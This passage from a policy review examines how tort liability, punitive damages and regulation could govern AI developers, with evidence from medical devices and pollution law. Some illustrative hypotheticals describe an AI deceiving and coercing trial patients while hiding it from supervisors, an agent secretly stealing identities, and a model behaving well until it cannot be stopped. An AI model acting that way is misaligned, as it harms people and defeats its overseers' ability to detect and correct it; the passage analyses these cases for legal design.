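where the margin is the most a consumer would pay minus the costs that safety work cannot reduce. Suppose the margin is $50 and preventable accidents cost $1, so the product is 50. New liability that adds $1 of preventable costs and $5 of unavoidable costs raises it to 45 × 2 = 90, and investment increases. If the new liability adds only 10 cents of preventable costs along with the $5, the product drops to 49.5, and investment falls slightly. In this example, liability reduces investment only when safety work could prevent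 almost none of the harm it covers.

As in Pommey's model of a company and its agent, the finding that moving liability changes nothing depends on both parties being able to pay. If a start-up with $1 million in assets causes $100 million of harm using a rich developer's AI, moving liability to the developer raises the payment from $1 million to $100 million.

### Who should be liable for false outputs

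Businesses will pay more for a safer AI model only if they can tell that it is safer. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes that customers cannot see how much a developer has invested in reliability. The paper models hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. The customer is an expert, such as a doctor choosing between a safe treatment and a risky one. The developer first invests in reliability and sets a price. The expert then decides whether to buy the AI and, after receiving its recommendation, whether to pay for a check before choosing a treatment.

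If the expert is liable for harm to the patient, she makes the right choices about checking and treatment. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that customers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but less than is best for society, and the expert usually checks too little and takes too many risks.

The better rule depends on how reliable the AI already is. Suppose a risky treatment brings benefits of $10,000 but does $40,000 of harm to 40% of patients, while a safe treatment has a net value of zero. The AI's recommendation is right unless it hallucinates, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. Checking a recommendation costs $500 and catches 80% of hallucinations. A liable doctor would ignore a recommendation of the risky treatment if the AI was reliable less than 13% of the time, check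 it if the AI was reliable between 13% and 88% of the time, and trust it without checking above 88%.

Suppose also that the doctor does not care about her reputation, and that liability would lead the developer to eliminate a fifth of the AI's hallucinations. The table gives the average value to society per patient, before subtracting the developer's spending on reliability.

| AI's initial reliability | Doctor liable | Developer liable |
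|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,425, with checks | $2,400, without checks |
| 90% | $5,100, without checks | $5,280, without checks |

At 50% reliability, making the doctor liable is better because her checks are worth more than the developer's improvement. At 90%, she wouldn't check under either rule, so making the developer liable is better. Even then, the developer would spend at most $160 per patient on an improvement worth $180.

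When the developer is liable, the doctor may be too cautious and avoid the AI altogether, because she knows that she won't bother to check it and that a bad outcome would still damage her reputation. De Chiara and colleagues also find that better technology can do harm if it leads doctors to stop checking when checks are still worthwhile. Better checking can make the AI less reliable, because the developer pays less in damages when doctors catch most of the AI's mistakes. In the example, making the AI reliable in one more case out of a hundred saves a liable developer $80 per patient if doctors never check, but only $16 if they always do.

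The law could also make the developer liable only if the expert checked the output. This preserves the expert's reason to check, but a court must be able to verify that the expert did so. De Chiara and colleagues find that the expert should be liable in fewer situations when this option is available.

Some developers take on liability by contract. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers whom copyright holders sue over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can both encourage customers to use the AI and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement.

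These results differ from Tsoy's because the businesses in his model see how much the developer has invested before they negotiate its fee. A safer AI model then earns a higher fee, whichever company is liable. De Chiara and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hay and Spier (2005), that making only a product's users liable works if they can pay and can see what the manufacturer has invested in safety. A frontier developer's customers may see some test results, but they will find it hard to judge the safety work behind them. Which company is liable would therefore matter less if an approval process published reliable test results.

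### Catastrophes and captured regulators

None of these models includes a regulator that the industry can influence, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Approval after a trial can still work when harm exceeds any firm's assets, but the trial may be dangerous or uninformative. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial with 1% of users does about 1% of the harm, but a single user who built a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe during the trial. A trial may also miss a rare disaster. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 1% chance of revealing the danger, while a release to a million users would have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster.

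The case for relying on approval alone fails if the regulator is captured. Suppose the regulator in the trial example permits an immediate full release as a favour to the developer. A developer that also sees a 40% chance of harm and can pay damages in full would still run the trial, because it would expect to lose $20 per user by skipping it. An optimistic developer, or one that can pay no more than its revenue, would release the AI to everyone. Liability therefore protects the public from a captured regulator only if the developer is realistic about the risk and able to pay.

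The backfiring result holds even when harms are large, because it does not depend on damages. Regulatory capture could make backfiring more common. In the example, the developer's profit rises when either standard applies only to the specialist and falls when a standard applies only to the developer. The developer therefore has a reason to lobby for rules that bind only its customers.

Tsoy's finding that moving liability between companies changes nothing doesn't hold when the harm exceeds what one of the companies could pay. The case for making developers liable once AI becomes reliable also weakens. A doctor's mistake usually harms one patient, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause the same mistake in thousands of hospitals, and the claims could bankrupt the developer. If the developer could pay only a quarter of the claims, it would spend no more than $40 per patient on the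 improvement worth $180.

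## Legal arguments over catastrophic harm from AI

No developer could pay for the largest accidents AI might cause, and after the worst of them there might be no courts left to hear a claim. Some legal scholars conclude that regulation has to be the main protection. Others want courts to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before any catastrophe happens.

*Lawfare*, an online publication about law and national security, published arguments for both positions in 2024. Van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should play a subsidiary role, filling the gap until governments regulate frontier AI and supporting regulation afterwards. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main means of governing AI and that other policies should fill its gaps.

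### The exchange in *Lawfare*

Both sides think AI companies understand their models better than regulators do. Weil, like Shavell's comparison, treats this as a reason to leave the choice of precautions to the companies and make them pay for the results. He adds that a jury decides after a model's failure has revealed something about the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that courts gain from judging each case after the event, but they doubt that judges and juries can assess technical precautions, especially when many of the available experts have close ties to the companies.

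That doubt applies mainly to negligence, which Weil also considers too narrow. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, asking whether they followed established safety practices without asking whether they should have released the model at all. He therefore wants strict liability, which courts could impose by classing the training and release of some AI models as abnormally dangerous.

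Regulators may fall behind the technology, but liability law can also develop slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a lawsuit can take years or even decades to reach judgment, and that most viable claims settle without producing any new law. Weil accepts this and wants legislatures to write the liability rules in advance. A developer will take more care as soon as it expects to have to pay damages, even if no case has reached court.

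This makes Weil's plan depend on politics almost as much as regulation does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that many courts in many states are harder for an industry to capture than one agency, although companies lobby legislatures to limit lawsuits. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan (2024) asked Weil how often legislatures make it easier to sue. Weil answered that they almost never do, and that many of the state legislators he had spoken to were afraid of opposing the technology industry. He hopes that politicians will one day consider outright bans on some models, and that liability will then look moderate.

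Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that causation can be hard to prove because many companies and users can stand between a developer and a victim. Weil compares AI with climate change, where nobody can trace an injury to a particular ton of carbon dioxide. An AI accident, by contrast, usually involves a particular system that harms particular people. This makes AI better suited to lawsuits than climate change, but it doesn't mean victims will usually be able to prove their case. Courts also require that the harm was foreseeable. Weil thinks any developer can foresee that an AI system might misbehave, though almost never exactly how, so the result will depend on how broadly a court describes the danger.

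The sharpest disagreement is about defendants' ability to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues think damages cannot overcome the judgment-proof problem, and add that judges sometimes limit liability simply because it would be enormous. Weil agrees that existing law does too little to deter very large harms, but thinks a new kind of punitive damages could solve the problem.

### Later positions

Ramakrishnan, one of the three authors who called tort law subsidiary, has since become more critical of it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he still prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because negligence takes better account of AI's benefits to other people. In a summary for The ALI Adviser, he adds that only negligence is broad enough to cover a developer's internal use of a model, poor security and open release as well as ordinary sales. He would also make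 negligence easier to prove. If an AI model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, such as theft, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of the developer's wrongdoing.

Ramakrishnan now calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing frontier AI. A developer that never tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen has no damaging report to hand over in a lawsuit. In 2024, he and his co-authors suggested legislatures could fix this by requiring such tests, counting them as evidence of care, or using strict liability for some risks. He now thinks no change to the liability rules would be enough, and wants the government or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate the dangers.

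Weil has continued to propose the same measures. A notice from Harvard College (2026) for a talk that February lists strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally to punish malicious or reckless conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using them to make developers pay for catastrophes before they happen. A developer would owe punitive damages after a near miss, an accident whose damages it can afford but that could easily have been far worse.

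His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The patients fall ill and sue. The case shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goals, and its developer was lucky that the goal was only to finish a trial.

Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million. Suppose the release also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a near miss, in which case the court would add $10 billion in punitive damages to the victims' compensation. Before the release, the developer therefore expects to pay $10 million in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. The same reasoning explains why damages of *h/q* make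 up for injurers who escape being sued.

The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Leaving out one term for now, a victim receives

*N × (victim's compensation ÷ expected compensation)*,

where *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, and expected compensation is the average amount that the developer could have expected to pay all victims when it released the model. If the near miss does $100 million of harm, expected compensation is $100,000, so the victims together receive 1,000 times *N*, or $10 billion.

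Weil does not apply the formula consistently. In *Lawfare*, he imagines that 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm and that the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion, so he awards each patient $20 million. That is right only if the harm to the patients was certain to happen. If its probability was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. He also suggests that a jury could calculate expected compensation from the harm the system actually did. In the $10 trillion case, this would reduce the award from $10 billion to $10 million, and the developer would have expected to pay $10,000.

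### Legal barriers

Existing law would block most of these punitive awards. Victims would have to prove malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks would be impossible in most AI cases. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on injuries that never happened. Economists have long argued that punitive damages should depend on how often injurers escape paying, but courts have not adopted the idea. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route to these awards.

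The Constitution would still limit the punitive damages a legislature could allow. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million where compensation was $1 million. It said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. In the $10 trillion example, punitive damages are 100 times the compensation. A limit of nine times would reduce them to $900 million, so the developer would expect to pay for only 9% of the catastrophic risk.

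Weil replies that some precedents allow high multiples, and that a statute could give companies the fair warning due process requires. But *State Farm* also concerned whether the punishment was proportionate to the harm, and a statutory warning would not necessarily satisfy the Court on that point.

### Disagreement about the probabilities

The award is proportional to the estimated chance of catastrophe. In the example, the award would be $1 billion if the chance were one in ten million and $100 billion if it were one in 100,000. AI experts' estimates of the chance differ by more than this factor of 100.

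Weil wants specialists to test for particular routes to disaster. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would take it. The jury would have to use the estimate that a reasonable developer should have made at the time of release. Weil points out that regulators also need some view of the risk to decide how strict to be. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula based on a checklist of danger signs, but Weil considers that formula arbitrary.

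He told Filan that jury mistakes are acceptable as long as they are not biased in one direction. This is true only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose half of all juries would award $1 billion and the other half $19 billion, an average of $10 billion. A developer with only $10 billion would pay either $1 billion or $10 billion, an average of $5.5 billion.

Juries would also have to put a value on the deaths in a catastrophe. Almost no state allows damages for the value of a life to the person who lost it. Under a literal reading of these rules, damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, because there would be no medical bills and no surviving relatives. Weil doubts that a court would read the rules that literally, but he wants legislatures to change them.

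### Ability to pay and hidden warnings

Near-miss damages do not solve the judgment-proof problem, because the developer must still be able to pay the award. A developer with $10 billion can be charged in full for the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe only if near misses are at least 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe. As Weil understands it, liability insurance currently tops out at around $10 billion. A proposal in Lawfare would have frontier companies share some liability, but Weil estimates that holding several parties liable together would raise the largest payable harm less than tenfold.

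A developer might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a $2 million filter cuts the chance of a near miss from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand and leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Under Weil's formula, the award after a near miss rises to $100 billion. A developer that could pay this would still expect to pay $10 million in punitive damages, so it would gain almost nothing from the filter. For a developer with only $10 billion, the filter would cut expected punitive damages from $10 million to $1 million. The public would be less likely to get a warning, with no reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

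Weil replies that damages should depend on how far precautions against the accident also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The formula above omits the term for this, which uses an elasticity. If precautions that halve the chance of an accident also halve the chance of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2. The full formula multiplies each award by the accident's elasticity, divided by the average elasticity of all the accidents that the release might cause.

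Suppose an AI model might deceive patients or miscalculate their doses. Each accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would do $100 million of harm. The elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for miscalculation. Punitive damages are about $8.3 billion for deception and $1.7 billion for miscalculation, so the developer has more to gain from preventing deception.

The formula does not help when every accident is weakly connected to the catastrophe, because it compares accidents only with each other. If every accident had an elasticity of 0.2, each award would stay at its full amount, and a developer with limited assets could still gain by suppressing the accidents. In reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil described a stricter rule that allows punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions reduce both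 the accident risk and the catastrophic risk. If this meant multiplying the award by 0.2, the developer would pay for only a fifth of the catastrophic risk.

The scheme also fails if a dangerous model gives no warning, for example because it behaves well until nobody can stop it. Weil accepts this and says governments would need other policies for such risks.

### What liability would leave undone

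Even a developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would spend too little on some safety research. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil explains that such research is a public good because one developer can use a discovery without leaving less for the others, and discoveries are hard to keep secret. Suppose a method for making models honest costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million in damages. It would save the industry $100 million, but no developer would pay for it alone. Weil recommends prizes and public subsidies for such research.

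Liability also fails to cover harm that results from a long chain of different actors' decisions. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and begin to catch up, and OpenAI responds by taking less care and causes an accident. No court would hold Meta liable, so he thinks some direct regulation of openly released models may be justified. Election interference is also unlikely to give anyone a claim for damages.

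Some of those responsible would be beyond the courts' reach. Developers could move to countries with weaker liability rules, and victims might be unable to collect from a foreign company with no local assets. Governments can refuse to let people sue them, and Weil doubts that damages would influence officials much. Private developers may be unable to keep out another country's hackers, however large their liability, so Weil would combine some security rules with direct government help.

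Mitja Kovač, who studies the economics of law, argues that AI is judgment-proof and should therefore be regulated ex ante. The argument is strongest if the law treats the AI system itself as the wrongdoer, since software has no assets. If the developer is liable instead, damages still encourage it to prevent accidents that it could pay for. Kovač's conclusion then applies mainly to catastrophes, where damages would exceed what the developer could pay.

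### Frazier's case against relying on state courts

Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, has a different objection to making tort law the main control on AI. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that judges without technical training could shape the industry in ways nobody intended. State governments may lack the staff to enforce their own rules, and qualified auditors are scarce. Legislators, mostly in the states, were considering more than 1,000 AI bills when he wrote. He expects large companies to cope with many different sets of rules more easily than small companies, and wants Congress to prevent the states from creating fifty separate regimes.

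Frazier does not oppose every lawsuit. He thinks a mother's claim against the chatbot company Character.AI, which she filed after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, was clearly warranted.

Weil responded in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that disagreement about AI is a reason to use liability. Regulators need some agreement in advance on how much risk is acceptable, whereas courts can wait until someone is hurt. This is a good answer for ordinary compensation but a weaker one for punitive damages, which would require a jury to settle the disputed probability of a catastrophe.

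He also argues that strict liability cannot produce a patchwork of safety requirements, because it doesn't require any particular precaution. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he helped design, would impose a narrow form of strict liability. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable online business, and it secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. If other states passed similar laws, developers would not face conflicting requirements, though the amount they owed could vary by state.

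### Trading safety records for limited liability

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding developers for documenting their safety work. Developers would record the dangerous capabilities they discovered, the precautions they took and their reasons for accepting the remaining risks. A federal body would certify developers that met its standards and cap their liability. The proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident.

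They argue that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could save. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that AI companies have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. A court could treat the lack of such a plan as negligence, though victims would also have to prove that a plan would have prevented their injuries.

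Rewarding record-keeping would partly answer Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. But the cap, like a shortage of assets, would weaken their incentive to act on what they found. Under strict liability, a $500 million cap on damages for the earlier $1 billion accident would lead a rich developer to drop $6 million of precautions, which the certifying body would then have to require. Kierans and colleagues recognise that paperwork is not enough, and cite research on how Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures but overlooked uncomfortable facts before the Fukushima disaster. Their proposal draws on comparisons with nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, but these do not measure how a cap would affect AI developers' spending on safety.

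Weil opposes copying the Price-Anderson Act for AI. He thinks regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so capping their operators' liability does less damage. Since nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe, he wants developers or their insurers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes.

### How each position would treat an approved risk

Suppose an agency approves a model despite a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the model then causes a near miss that does $100 million of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep the American default, under which the approval would count as evidence of reasonable care but the victims could still win. They do not rule out a compliance defence but warn that it could freeze safety practices at an early stage. Kierans and colleagues would let the victims sue a certified developer but recover no more than the cap.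 Frazier would have Congress replace the states' different rules, and leaves open whether federal approval should end claims. If Kovač is right, the approval itself would have to provide most of the protection.

Weil would make the developer pay the $100 million and another $10 billion despite the approval. He wants any new regulatory statute to include a savings clause. The approval could help the victims, because the agency's one-in-a-million figure would give the jury a starting point for punitive damages. But if the agency had underestimated the risk tenfold, a jury that relied on its figure would award only a tenth of the right amount. Approval would also make punitive damages harder to win unless the law changed, because a developer that followed the government's decision would rarely seem reckless.

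Weil also suggests that regulators could set the amount of insurance a developer must carry, based on the worst harm its model could do, instead of approving or rejecting the model. The developer could then release the model if an insurer offered a policy the developer could afford. But if insurers will not cover more than about $10 billion, requiring full cover for a $10 trillion catastrophe would amount to a ban. A regulator that accepted a smaller policy would still be deciding how much of the risk the public should bear.

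## Measured effects of adding or removing liability in regulated industries

Several American industries have gained or lost tort liability while most of their safety rules stayed the same. Economists use these episodes to test whether liability makes regulated firms take more care. They compare firms affected by a legal change with similar firms that were not. If yearly injuries fell by 30 among the affected firms and by 20 among the others, they attribute a fall of 10 to the legal change. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if injuries would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the legal change.

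Most of the evidence comes from medical products. The FDA reviews many of them before they go on sale, and courts and Congress have changed how much its approval protects manufacturers from lawsuits.

### *Riegel* and *Wyeth*

In 1996, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review of medical devices. The review requires clinical data and is mandatory only for devices in the highest risk class, Class III, according to *Reassessing the Regulation of High Risk Medical Device Cases* (2019). A clause in a 1976 federal statute bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that this clause also covers state tort claims.

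The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that the ruling bars claims for strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing or labelling if they would require more than the FDA did. Patients can still sue over conduct that also broke the FDA's requirements. The ruling does not cover devices cleared through the lighter 510(k) review, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

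A year later, the Court reached the opposite result for a drug. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her arm after a clinician injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned about the danger but did not rule out that method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court voted six to three to let her keep her damages. The preemption clause in *Riegel* applies only to devices, and the rest of the federal food and drug statute does not directly address preemption, as the law firm Spilman Thomas & Battle points out. Wyeth could also have strengthened its warning without waiting for FDA permission, and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change.

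Few studies measure what happened after *Riegel*. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) compares devices that had premarket approval with relatively dangerous devices that had gone through the lighter review. Lawsuits against the approved devices fell significantly after 2008 relative to the others. They did not stop, partly because patients' lawyers turned to claims about manufacturing defects, which they hoped would escape the ruling. Devices in the second group, including metal hip implants and surgical mesh, faced waves of litigation in those years, which would make the relative fall larger than the effect of *Riegel* alone.

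*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael 2020) examines how manufacturers responded to the protection from lawsuits they gained under *Riegel*. After the ruling, approvals rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had been holding back some risky devices. But the number of approvals doesn't measure whether patients were better off. The additional devices may have treated people who had no good alternative, or a more cautious firm might have redesigned them. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, which is consistent with the ruling shifting liability from manufacturers to doctors. A study of injuries after *Riegel* would have to separate the effects of the doctors' response from those of the manufacturers'.

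### Lawsuits over devices the FDA had already reviewed

The main part of Galasso and Luo's study is about how firms behave during litigation. It covers 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and the large groups of federal lawsuits that judges handle together. In device categories where a firm faced such litigation at some point, it applied to the FDA to sell a new product in 37% of the years without an active case. During litigation, that share fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%.

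The decline in new products is statistically significant in the main estimates. It is half as large and only marginally significant when Galasso and Luo compare firms' products within very narrow classes of technology. Rival firms in the same category also introduced fewer products, but their decline was about half as large. Neither group introduced fewer products in other categories, and patenting did not fall. Product introductions returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the litigation ended.

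The delay matters because litigation typically lasted about seven years. Firms may delay partly because patients' lawyers can use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective. Liability can therefore discourage a firm from replacing a dangerous product just as its dangers are becoming clear.

Devices that firms introduced during litigation appear to have been safer than earlier ones, and devices introduced afterwards safer still. They had fewer reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and serious events made up a smaller share of the total. Firms were also more likely to file safety-related patents during the lawsuits, but not afterwards. Since the FDA regulated all these devices, the result suggests that liability can improve safety beyond what regulation achieves.

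The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the evidence for the delay. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so fewer injuries could mean a device was safer or that doctors used it less. Only 28 of the 2,089 product categories had litigation. Firms are also most likely to face lawsuits after an unusually bad product, so their next product might have been better even if nobody had sued.

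A reporting programme at the FDA provides better evidence on the probability of a lawsuit. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency let manufacturers in about 100 product categories report some problems in quarterly summaries that it did not publish. It received 5.8 million reports this way, compared with 8.2 million in its public database in the same period. Galasso and Luo found that litigation became more likely as the number of public reports rose, but that additional hidden reports made no difference. A regulator can therefore weaken liability by withholding accident reports, even if liability rules stay the same.

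### Vaccine makers after 1988

Vaccines are the clearest case in which liability seems to have added nothing to regulation. In 1988, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program sharply reduced manufacturers' liability by requiring families of injured children to seek compensation from a public fund before they could sue. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) found that the programme lowered vaccine prices without affecting safety. The paper suggests that FDA requirements already determined how much manufacturers invested in safety, so liability had been raising prices without increasing that investment.

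This fits Shavell's model of joint use, in which a strict standard can make liability redundant. But liability may still have had an effect, because serious vaccine injuries are rare and a small change in their number would be hard to detect. The programme also gave injured people a new way to claim compensation and put their injuries on record. A law that ended claims against AI developers without offering victims anything in return would be a different policy.

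In an earlier paper, Philipson and Sun estimated that exempting all well-regulated drugs from liability would give consumers an annual gain worth between 4% and 66% of drug sales. The range is wide because the gain depends on how much of a drug's marginal cost comes from liability. The estimate comes from a calibrated model of the drug market, not from observing such an exemption.

### When the FDA removed its review and liability returned

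Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases in which liability appears to have done better than regulation. The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device to a lower risk class. A move from Class III to Class II replaces premarket approval with the lighter 510(k) review, and a move from Class II to Class I generally removes that review. According to Rogers, manufacturers of Class II devices in the 1990s could often defend themselves in court by citing the FDA's clearance, so they lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I.

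Rogers compared reclassified devices with others that had similar records of innovation and harm beforehand. The results differ according to whether liability changed as well:

| Change | FDA review | Manufacturers' liability | Serious harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to Class II | Lighter | About the same | No consistent change, but hospitalisations may have risen |
| Class II to Class I in the 1990s | Removed | Higher | Hospitalisations fell by 61–71% |
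| Class II to Class I in 2015 | Removed | About the same | No detectable improvement |

Deaths also fell by an estimated 40–70% after the deregulation of the 1990s. They were already rare, at about one every five years for each type of device, so the decline amounts to one life saved per type every seven to twelve years.

Differences between firms support the idea that liability caused the improvement. Large firms became more than 150% more likely to file a patent that emphasised safety, while small firms responded less. Serious injuries also fell less among small firms' devices, and a rising share of the claims against those firms ended in bankruptcy. The judgment-proof problem would produce this pattern.

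The change in the law is less clear than it looks in the table. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) review does not impose the kind of device-specific safety requirements that would displace state tort claims. An earlier draft of *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) dates the deregulation it analysed to 1998. By then, many manufacturers of Class II devices may already have lost much of the protection from tort claims that deregulation supposedly removed.

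The estimated fall in hospitalisations also shrank from 93–97% in the 2023 draft to 61–71% in the later version. Both estimates use yearly counts that are not adjusted for how often doctors used each device. Rogers could make that adjustment for only 15 of the deregulated device types, though it made the improvement for these somewhat larger. The FDA had chosen to deregulate devices with few reported problems, so the results do not show what would happen if it stopped reviewing dangerous ones.

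Older types of device did better after reclassification than newer ones. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II made its problems more severe unless the type had existed for at least about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was about 63 years. These figures are imprecise, and the effect of age on moves to Class I was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when he used the number of serious events instead of their share of all events. But the pattern makes sense, because a firm can respond to the threat of a lawsuit only if it knows how its product might fail. Developers are still discovering how frontier AI models fail, so the ventilator tubing deregulated in the 1990s is a poor guide to how deregulation would affect these models.

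Evidence from vaccines and medical devices suggests that the value of liability depends on how much the regulator already demands. The FDA examines vaccines closely, and Philipson and colleagues detected no loss of safety when liability for them was reduced. Liability seems to have made a difference to safety for medical devices reviewed under the FDA's 510(k) process, which the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, judged insufficient to ensure safety. The comparison covers only a few products, but it is consistent with Shavell's model.

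### Liability that reached a supplier

Liability can also do harm if it falls on a company that earns little from the dangerous product. When a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied material for the implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied how the resulting rise in suppliers' liability risk affected innovation in medical implants. Patenting of medical implants fell sharply relative to unaffected technologies, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

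Large suppliers had stopped selling to implant makers because the possible damages were out of proportion to their profits from those sales. Firms that had nothing to do with the jaw implants could no longer buy the materials they needed. Patents do not measure how many patients this harmed, or how many of the lost implants would have been dangerous. But the case shows what can happen when a victim cannot collect from the firm that caused the injury and sues a richer supplier instead.

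If a small AI developer causes harm and cannot pay compensation, a company that rented it computing power or provided its training data may be in a position like DuPont's. A frontier developer whose customers cause harm is in a different position if it earns substantial fees from them and can make its model safer. Liability would be less likely to drive it out of the market and would give it a reason to make the model safer.

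Reducing liability can also reduce innovation. In 2017 work, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that had made it harder to sue doctors, compared with states that had not. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits may have less reason to pay for equipment that prevents mistakes. Together with the jaw implant case, this suggests that liability encourages safety technology when it falls on someone who can make good use of that technology.

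### Changes in what injurers can be made to pay

The studies described so far concern whether victims may sue. Others, mostly from environmental law, examine whether a successful claim would cost the injurer anything. In the environmental studies, pollution rules stayed in place while firms' exposure to damages changed.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule from the early 2000s that required oil and gas producers to obtain a bond, under which an insurer or bank promised to pay if they abandoned their wells without cleaning up. Before the rule, a small producer could leave this cost to the state by going bankrupt. Boomhower used state records on producers and wells to compare firms before and after the rule applied to them. Small firms' environmental performance improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to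 larger firms with better environmental records, while some high-cost wells that had done more harm than good closed.

The rule affected both care and the activity level, as Shavell's theory of judgment-proof injurers predicts. But it also barred firms without a bond from operating, so its effects cannot be attributed to liability alone. Some of the improvement may have come from keeping out firms that no insurer would back, and a licensing agency might have achieved the same by turning them away. Abandoned wells are also common and fairly predictable, so an insurer can estimate the cost of plugging one, but it cannot estimate the cost of a catastrophe caused by AI.

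Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured the effect of reducing parent companies' liability for pollution. Federal law makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated land, but regional courts had disagreed about when a parent company must pay for its subsidiary's cleanup. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court set a single standard, which gave parents more protection in the regions where courts had been strictest. Akey and Appel compared the toxic emissions that plants in those regions and elsewhere reported to the Environmental Protection Agency.

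Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from liability under *Bestfoods* increased their toxic emissions by between 5% and 9%, mainly by investing less in pollution control, not by producing more. The plants were subject to the same environmental regulations as before, so this is some of the most direct evidence that liability can make firms take precautions that regulation alone does not. The main limitation is that the plants report their own emissions, and the harm from those emissions depends on who is exposed to them. The effect is also modest, though *Bestfoods* only narrowed parents' liability.

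Firms can weaken liability by moving dangerous work into companies with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, compared the growth in the number of small firms across industries that exposed workers to different levels of hazard. They attributed an increase of about 20% in the number of small corporations in the American economy between 1967 and 1980 to the avoidance of liability. However, hazardous industries may have gained small firms for other reasons, such as changes in technology or regulation. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found little sign of this strategy, as only one was a subsidiary. A medical device firm with a valuable brand may have more to lose from this strategy than a chemical contractor.

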